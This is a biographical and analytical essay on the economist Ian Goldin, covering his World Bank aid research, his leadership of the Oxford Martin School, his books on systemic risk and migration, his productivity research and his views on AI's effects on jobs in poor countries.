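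This dispute weakens the bank's poverty estimate less than it may seem. Collier and Dollar used a broader measure of policy and found that aid had a larger effect on growth and that this effect depended less on policy. Even so, when Beynon ran their model under 25 sets of assumptions, sub-Saharan Africa's ideal share of aid ranged from 25 to 83 per cent. Rogers had acknowledged in an endnote that other researchers could not find the link between aid and policy, and that readers should treat his numbers as approximations.

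The paper by Goldin's team looks more like a summary of an argument that was already prevailing than the cause of the 2002 increase in American aid. Easterly traces an "unusually clear link" from Burnside and Dollar's regression to President George W. Bush's decision to raise aid by $5 billion, about half. Newspapers and aid agencies had repeated the regression's finding for years, and Wolfensohn called for roughly a doubling of aid shortly before the Monterrey conference. Bush announced the increase on 14 March 2002, four days before the conference opened, although Goldin's team may have circulated drafts earlier.

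### Vice-president, 2003 to 2006

Goldin's promotion in 2003 moved him from research to diplomacy. According to the International Growth Centre's profile, he was responsible for the bank's relationship with all developed countries and with key institutions, including the United Nations. Rich countries are the bank's largest shareholders and pay for most of IDA, so he was now dealing with the governments that the 2002 paper was meant to persuade.

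According to his official biography, he also "led" the bank's collaboration with the UN. Neither account mentions a specific agreement he negotiated or an amount he raised.

Goldin's main publication from these years is *Globalization for Development* (2006), which he wrote with the economist Kenneth Reinert. They examined trade, finance, aid, migration and the spread of ideas, and argued that each can reduce poverty, but not automatically, because much depends on how governments manage them. Trade does less to reduce poverty, for example, when rich countries protect their farmers. The book combined Goldin's trade research in Paris with the bank's work on aid.

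### James Martin's school

James Martin, a British author who had grown rich from writing and consulting on computing, gave Oxford about $100 million to found the James Martin 21st Century School in 2005. It became the Oxford Martin School in 2010. *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (Oxford Martin School, 2006) presents an October 2006 interview in which Goldin asked Martin about his vision for the century and his new book of the same name.

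Goldin had started as director the month before. In Times Higher Education's *The developing world must have a central say on climate change* (2006), he said his job was to "build bridges" between the school's institutes, the wider university and academics elsewhere, and to create links with policymakers. He also wanted to build research capacity in Africa, so that poorer countries would have a central say on climate change and migration. According to the article, the school already contained "a number of institutes", so the title "founding director" in his official biography is right only in the sense that he was the first director.

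The Future of Humanity Institute was one of the groups Goldin inherited, although some accounts say he established it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to research threats to humanity's long-term survival, and it became one of the first academic centres to study the dangers of advanced AI. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Goldin had stepped down as the school's director well before that dispute.

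The gerontologist Sarah Harper founded the Institute of Ageing even earlier, in 1998. The Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford opened during Goldin's time, in 2012, with support from a New York foundation of the same name.

The school looked for research that addressed global problems, crossed disciplines and would struggle to find money elsewhere. Martin's gift paid for the first programmes. In 2009 he offered up to $50 million more, on condition that other donors matched it, so academics who wanted a share had to find outside backers. Goldin therefore had a large part in raising money. In a later partnership, the bank Citi supported the programme on technology and employment, which began in January 2015. Citi and the programme's researchers jointly published seven reports between 2015 and 2023.

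By the time Goldin stepped down in September 2016, the school had established 45 programmes and brought together more than 500 academics, according to his official biography. His profile on The Conversation gives the number of academics as over 300. The larger figure may include everyone who took part over the decade, and the smaller only those active at a given time. The school had grown a great deal, and the matched funding suggests that Goldin's fundraising contributed much to that growth. The biography also calls the school the world's leading centre of its kind, which is the school's own opinion.

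### The 47 per cent estimate

The school's best-known result came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne, not from Goldin. In 2013 they estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning a probability of 70 per cent or more. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those answers and on official job descriptions, and used it to score 702 occupations. Jobs that called for creativity, social skill or fine manual work generally scored as safer.

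The Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* counts more than 22,500 citations by October 2026. The White House applied the method in 2016 and found that 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, compared with 4 per cent of those paying over $40. The Bank of England used it to suggest that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk.

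Critics objected that Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations, although people with the same job title do different things. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks and estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The difference in method largely explains the gap between this figure and Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, since many workers in "risky" occupations spent part of their day on tasks that were hard to automate.

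The school now stresses that the estimate concerned what technology could do and did not predict how many jobs would disappear or when. That is mostly fair, though Frey and Osborne had suggested a timeframe of perhaps a decade or two. The United States had over twenty million more jobs in 2023 than in 2013, which disproves the popular reading of the figure as a forecast of job losses, but not the estimate itself.

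Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations now looks less accurate. They gave both application software developers and authors about a 4 per cent chance of computerisation, but writing code and prose were among the first tasks that generative AI did well.

### The Commission for Future Generations

Goldin had a more direct part in the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, which he initiated and vice-chaired. Pascal Lamy, who led the World Trade Organization until August 2013, chaired it. According to Columbia University's *Ian Goldin*, the commission had 19 members and aimed to counter short-term thinking in politics and business and to find ways past deadlock in international negotiations. The members included Stern and Trevor Manuel, the finance minister who had overseen the DBSA, so Goldin was drawing on contacts from both his previous employers.

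The commission published *Now for the Long Term* in October 2013. Its main proposals were:

- a climate coalition of G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities
- CyberEx, a platform on which governments and companies would share warnings of cyberattacks
- Worldstat, an agency to check the quality of global statistics
- a voluntary exchange through which countries would co-ordinate company taxation and act against tax avoidance
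- "Fit Cities", a network of cities working against chronic diseases such as diabetes
- expiry dates for international institutions, so that each would have to justify its continued existence
- an end to harmful subsidies for fossil fuels and farming, and less discounting of future people's interests in public decisions

No government or international body set up Worldstat, CyberEx or the climate coalition as the commission had designed them, but some of the commission's aims advanced by other routes. Countries later co-operated more closely against corporate tax avoidance through an OECD project that G20 leaders had endorsed a month before the report appeared. In September 2024 the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which also expresses concern for people not yet born but creates none of the institutions the commission had proposed.

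## Books, views on artificial intelligence and present posts

Like the commission, Goldin argued in the books he wrote as the school's director that political institutions could not keep up with global problems. In *Divided Nations* (2013) he applied this argument to climate change, cybersecurity, pandemics, migration and finance. A year later he and the economist Mike Mariathasan published *The Butterfly Defect*, which tries to explain why such problems spread so far.

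### Systemic risk in *The Butterfly Defect*

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and disables the whole. Goldin and Mariathasan argue that globalisation creates this risk in the same way that it creates wealth. Their main example is the financial crisis of 2008, which Goldin had analysed with Tiffany Vogel in a 2010 paper, *Global Governance and Systemic Risk in the 21st Century*.

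American lenders sold their mortgages to investment banks, which bundled them into securities and sold those around the world. Because of these connections, a wave of defaults in Florida could cost a German bank money. Banks had also repackaged many of the securities several times and insured them with derivatives, and this complexity meant that few people could tell who would bear the losses. When Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, lenders could not tell sound borrowers from unsound ones and cut lending to both. A money-market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds that held none.

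Matters were worse because a single insurer, AIG, had guaranteed many of these securities. Its collapse would have hit banks across the United States and Europe at the same time, so the American government lent it $85 billion the day after Lehman failed.

A hypothetical bank with £5 of its own capital and £20 lent to other banks shows why this is hard to fix. If it has lent £10 to each of two banks and one of them fails, it loses £10 and fails too. If it has lent £2 to each of ten banks, it can survive two failures, which cost it £4. A third brings the loss to £6 and makes it fail, along with every other bank that spread its lending in the same way. More connections therefore protect the system against small shocks but expose it to large ones. Reducing concentration can also mean adding connections, so reducing one of the book's three causes can increase another.

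Goldin and Mariathasan oppose a retreat from globalisation. They recommend more transparency, spare capacity in firms that have cut their stocks to the minimum, production spread over more places, and stronger co-operation between governments. All of these measures cost money in ordinary years, so firms and governments tend to neglect them.

Later research on trade supports part of the theory but suggests that it gives too little weight to how connections absorb shocks. *Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren, Lisicky and Tenreyro, 2020) estimated that trade had made incomes less volatile in most countries in recent decades, because a country that buys and sells abroad depends less on conditions at home. *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (Bonadio and colleagues, 2021) modelled the Covid-19 lockdowns in 64 countries and attributed a quarter of the fall in output to disruption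 passed along global supply chains, a large share that supports the book. But it also found that bringing supply chains home would not in general have helped, since lockdowns closed domestic suppliers too. This result weakens the case for economic nationalism and fits Goldin's advice to manage globalisation instead of reversing it.

Another weakness of the theory is that it explains how a failure could spread but not how likely it is to spread. This matters for the credit Goldin received in 2020. The media list on his website includes a March 2020 headline about an "economist who saw it coming". *The Butterfly Defect* has a chapter on pandemics that stresses air travel and crowded cities, but many others had given the same warning. In 2008, the British government's first National Risk Register had already ranked pandemic influenza above every other risk for its likely impact.

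### Migration, cities and the pandemic

Most of Goldin's other books since 2011 return to migration or to the problems of rapid change:

- *Exceptional People* (2011), with Geoffrey Cameron and Meera Balarajan, is a history of migration and a case for more of it. They argue that migrants usually benefit both the countries they enter and the ones they leave.
- *Age of Discovery* (2016), with Chris Kutarna, compares the present with the European Renaissance, when printing and new sea routes brought discovery and upheaval together.
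- *Terra Incognita* (2020), with Robert Muggah, uses 100 maps to explain global trends such as urbanisation, inequality and climate change.
- *Rescue* (2021) rejects the idea of simply bouncing back from Covid-19. World of Books, a bookseller, summarises its hope that the crisis could prompt reform as the Second World War prompted Britain's welfare state.
- *Age of the City* (2023), with Tom Lee-Devlin, argues that cities drive prosperity but that the inequality within and between them threatens it.
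- *The Shortest History of Migration* (2024) retells the subject of *Exceptional People* for a general reader, starting with the first human journeys out of Africa.

Goldin does not appear to have published a book in 2025 or 2026. He planned to spend a 2025–26 fellowship at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences preparing his next book, on the trends that shape global risk.

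He has also presented several BBC radio programmes on these themes. *After the Crash* (2018) covered the political and economic consequences of the 2008 financial crisis, *The Pandemic That Changed the World* (2020) was about Covid-19, and *The Death of Globalisation?* (2023) examined whether globalisation was ending.

### Why productivity slowed

Goldin's most substantial academic work of this period is *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?*, published with Pantelis Koutroumpis, François Lafond and Julian Winkler in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in March 2024. It compares the years after 2005 with the decade before in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Annual growth in output per hour worked was 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points lower in the later period, depending on the country. Over ten years, a shortfall of that size leaves output per hour roughly 8 to 17 per cent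 lower than it would otherwise have been.

Economists usually begin by splitting productivity growth into parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of skills + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is what remains after counting capital and skills. It reflects technology and organisation, but also errors in the data. Goldin and his co-authors traced most of the slowdown to this residual and to slower growth in capital per worker. Manufacturing contributed more to the slowdown than any other sector.

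The split shows where growth disappeared, not why. The team therefore worked through the explanations that other economists had proposed and estimated how much each could account for. They concluded that no single one was enough, but that several together accounted for much of the slowdown:

- **Mismeasurement.** Official statistics may miss improvements in quality, especially in digital products, and so understate growth.
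- **Weaker investment.** Firms added less equipment and fewer buildings per worker than before.
- **Intangible capital.** Software, research and brands grew more slowly, and other firms gained less from them.
- **Trade.** World trade stopped growing much faster than output, which reduced the gains from specialisation and competition.
- **Allocation.** Workers and capital moved less readily from weak firms to productive ones.

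Shifts of workers between sectors and a smaller contribution from education may also have mattered in some countries.

Mismeasurement is the most appealing of these explanations, because it would mean that people are better off than the figures suggest. But it could explain the slowdown only if it had become much worse after 2005. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown was costing the United States about $2.7 trillion of output a year, far more than plausible estimates of the uncounted value of free digital services. Goldin and his co-authors were right to treat mismeasurement as only a secondary explanation.

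The estimates for the other causes are also not fully separate. When trade slows, weak firms face less foreign competition and keep workers who would otherwise have moved, so part of the loss from trade may appear again under allocation. Adding the estimates could count that part twice.

Innovation itself may also have become harder, a major explanation that the team could assess only qualitatively. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But governments and firms had also hired many more researchers, so harder research need not mean slower progress overall.

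The paper provides little information about generative AI because INET Oxford, the university's Institute for New Economic Thinking, issued it as a working paper in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. In August 2023, a Brazilian financial site quoted Goldin in a headline as saying that AI was not bringing productivity or income.

### Artificial intelligence, jobs and poor countries

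Goldin's public comments on AI had begun much earlier and mostly concerned work. In a short talk, *The Future of Machine Intelligence*, Goldin (2014) said that "47% of future jobs will be taken by machines". He added that machines could not manage wisdom, sensitivity or tenderness, and called for good governance of cyberspace. The 47% figure came from Frey and Osborne, and within months of its publication Goldin, then the school's director, was helping to spread it as a forecast. The school now warns against reading it that way.

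By 2019 Goldin had turned to poorer countries. In the BBC programme *Will AI Kill Development?*, broadcast that April, he asked, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Will AI kill development?*, whether robots would close off the traditional route to prosperity. Countries such as South Korea had grown richer this way since the Second World War, using cheap labour to make goods for export and then moving on to more skilled work.

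A robot can block this route without replacing anyone in a poor country. Suppose a shirt sewn in a low-income country costs $2 in wages and $1 in shipping, and a machine in Europe could do the same sewing for $2.50. No factory in the poor country would install the machine, because it costs more than the worker. But a European retailer would save 50 cents by having the shirt made in Europe, and the poor country would lose the job or never get it.

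That distinction matters because the usual estimates count jobs that already exist. *Technology at Work v2.0*, which the school's researchers and Citi published in January 2016, put the share of jobs at risk of automation at 77 per cent in China and 85 per cent in Ethiopia. Recent figures for generative AI are far lower. The report accompanying the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in poorer countries at risk, less than a third of the rate in rich ones. Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice-president, gave similar figures of about 5 and 15 per cent in GZERO Media's *AI For Good Summit* (2026), and said AI was more likely to create opportunities in developing countries than eliminate them.

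The two sets of numbers measure different things. The 2016 estimates covered every kind of automation that was technically possible, including in farm and factory work. The newer figures are for generative AI, which mainly affects office work, and office work is scarcer in poor countries. They are good news for people who have jobs there now, but they do not settle Goldin's question about the export jobs that those countries had hoped to attract. The World Bank thinks AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might have taken a century, but only if their governments quickly improve electricity supply, internet access, skills and institutions.

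Goldin has made few prominent statements of his own on AI since 2025. His website's media list has about forty entries from January 2025 to July 2026, mostly on tariffs, migration and China. Only one has AI in its title, "AI and the Future of Jobs and Society", published in the *Business Herald* in March 2026. The site also lists two Oxford talks, "AI, Jobs and Inequality" in March 2025 and "AI and Jobs" a year later, and he discussed AI alongside globalisation and migration in an August 2025 podcast. So work and inequality are still his main interest in AI. None of the titles from these two years concerns catastrophic risk from AI or its regulation, though he had spoken at Oxford on AI's "societal and regulatory implications" in September 2022. This is a noticeable gap for someone who wrote a book on systemic risk, though his next book may fill it.

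### Posts, directorships and honours

In late 2026 Goldin is still Professor of Globalisation and Development at Oxford. He leads three research programmes at the Oxford Martin School, on technological and economic change, the future of work and the future of development. However, *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an Arab News columnist profile that includes an article from March 2026, lists Frey as director of the future of work programme. The two men may share the work, or one of the descriptions may be out of date.

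His position at Balliol College is also uncertain. The University of Oxford's profile describes him as a Professorial Fellow who sits on the college's governing body, but Balliol lists him as a Special Supernumerary Fellow. Balliol's page should be the more reliable source for his title, but it mentions no book later than *Age of Discovery*, so his title may have changed since it was written.

Outside Oxford, Goldin chairs CORE Econ, which produces free economics textbooks and tries to bring subjects such as inequality and climate change into introductory courses. He was also a founder of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank on emerging technologies. Oxford calls him a "founding Director" and the London Speaker Bureau a "founding trustee". Both titles probably mean that he joined its first board, not that he ran it. He has been a visiting fellow at the Stellenbosch Institute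 for Advanced Study in South Africa since 2017. His Stanford fellowship was for the 2025–26 academic year.

Oxford's profile appears to overstate Goldin's past company directorships. It says he has been a non-executive director of "six leading Fortune 100 firms". The Fortune 100 are the hundred largest American companies by revenue. Columbia University names four of his boards: Old Mutual, an insurer with South African roots; Implenia, a Swiss construction company; CDC, now British International Investment, which belongs to the British government; and Metropolitan Life. Of these, only Metropolitan Life could qualify, and only if the name refers to the American insurer MetLife and not to the South African company once called Metropolitan Life. Even if both unnamed firms were in the Fortune 100, the total would be at most three. The London Speaker Bureau's version, "six publicly listed global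 firms", is closer, though CDC was not listed.

In 2000, while Goldin was running the DBSA, France made him a chevalier of the Ordre national du Mérite for services to development. Several biographies describe this as a knighthood. *Chevalier* means "knight", but it is the lowest of the order's five grades and does not carry the title "Sir". The World Economic Forum had named him a Global Leader for Tomorrow in 1998.
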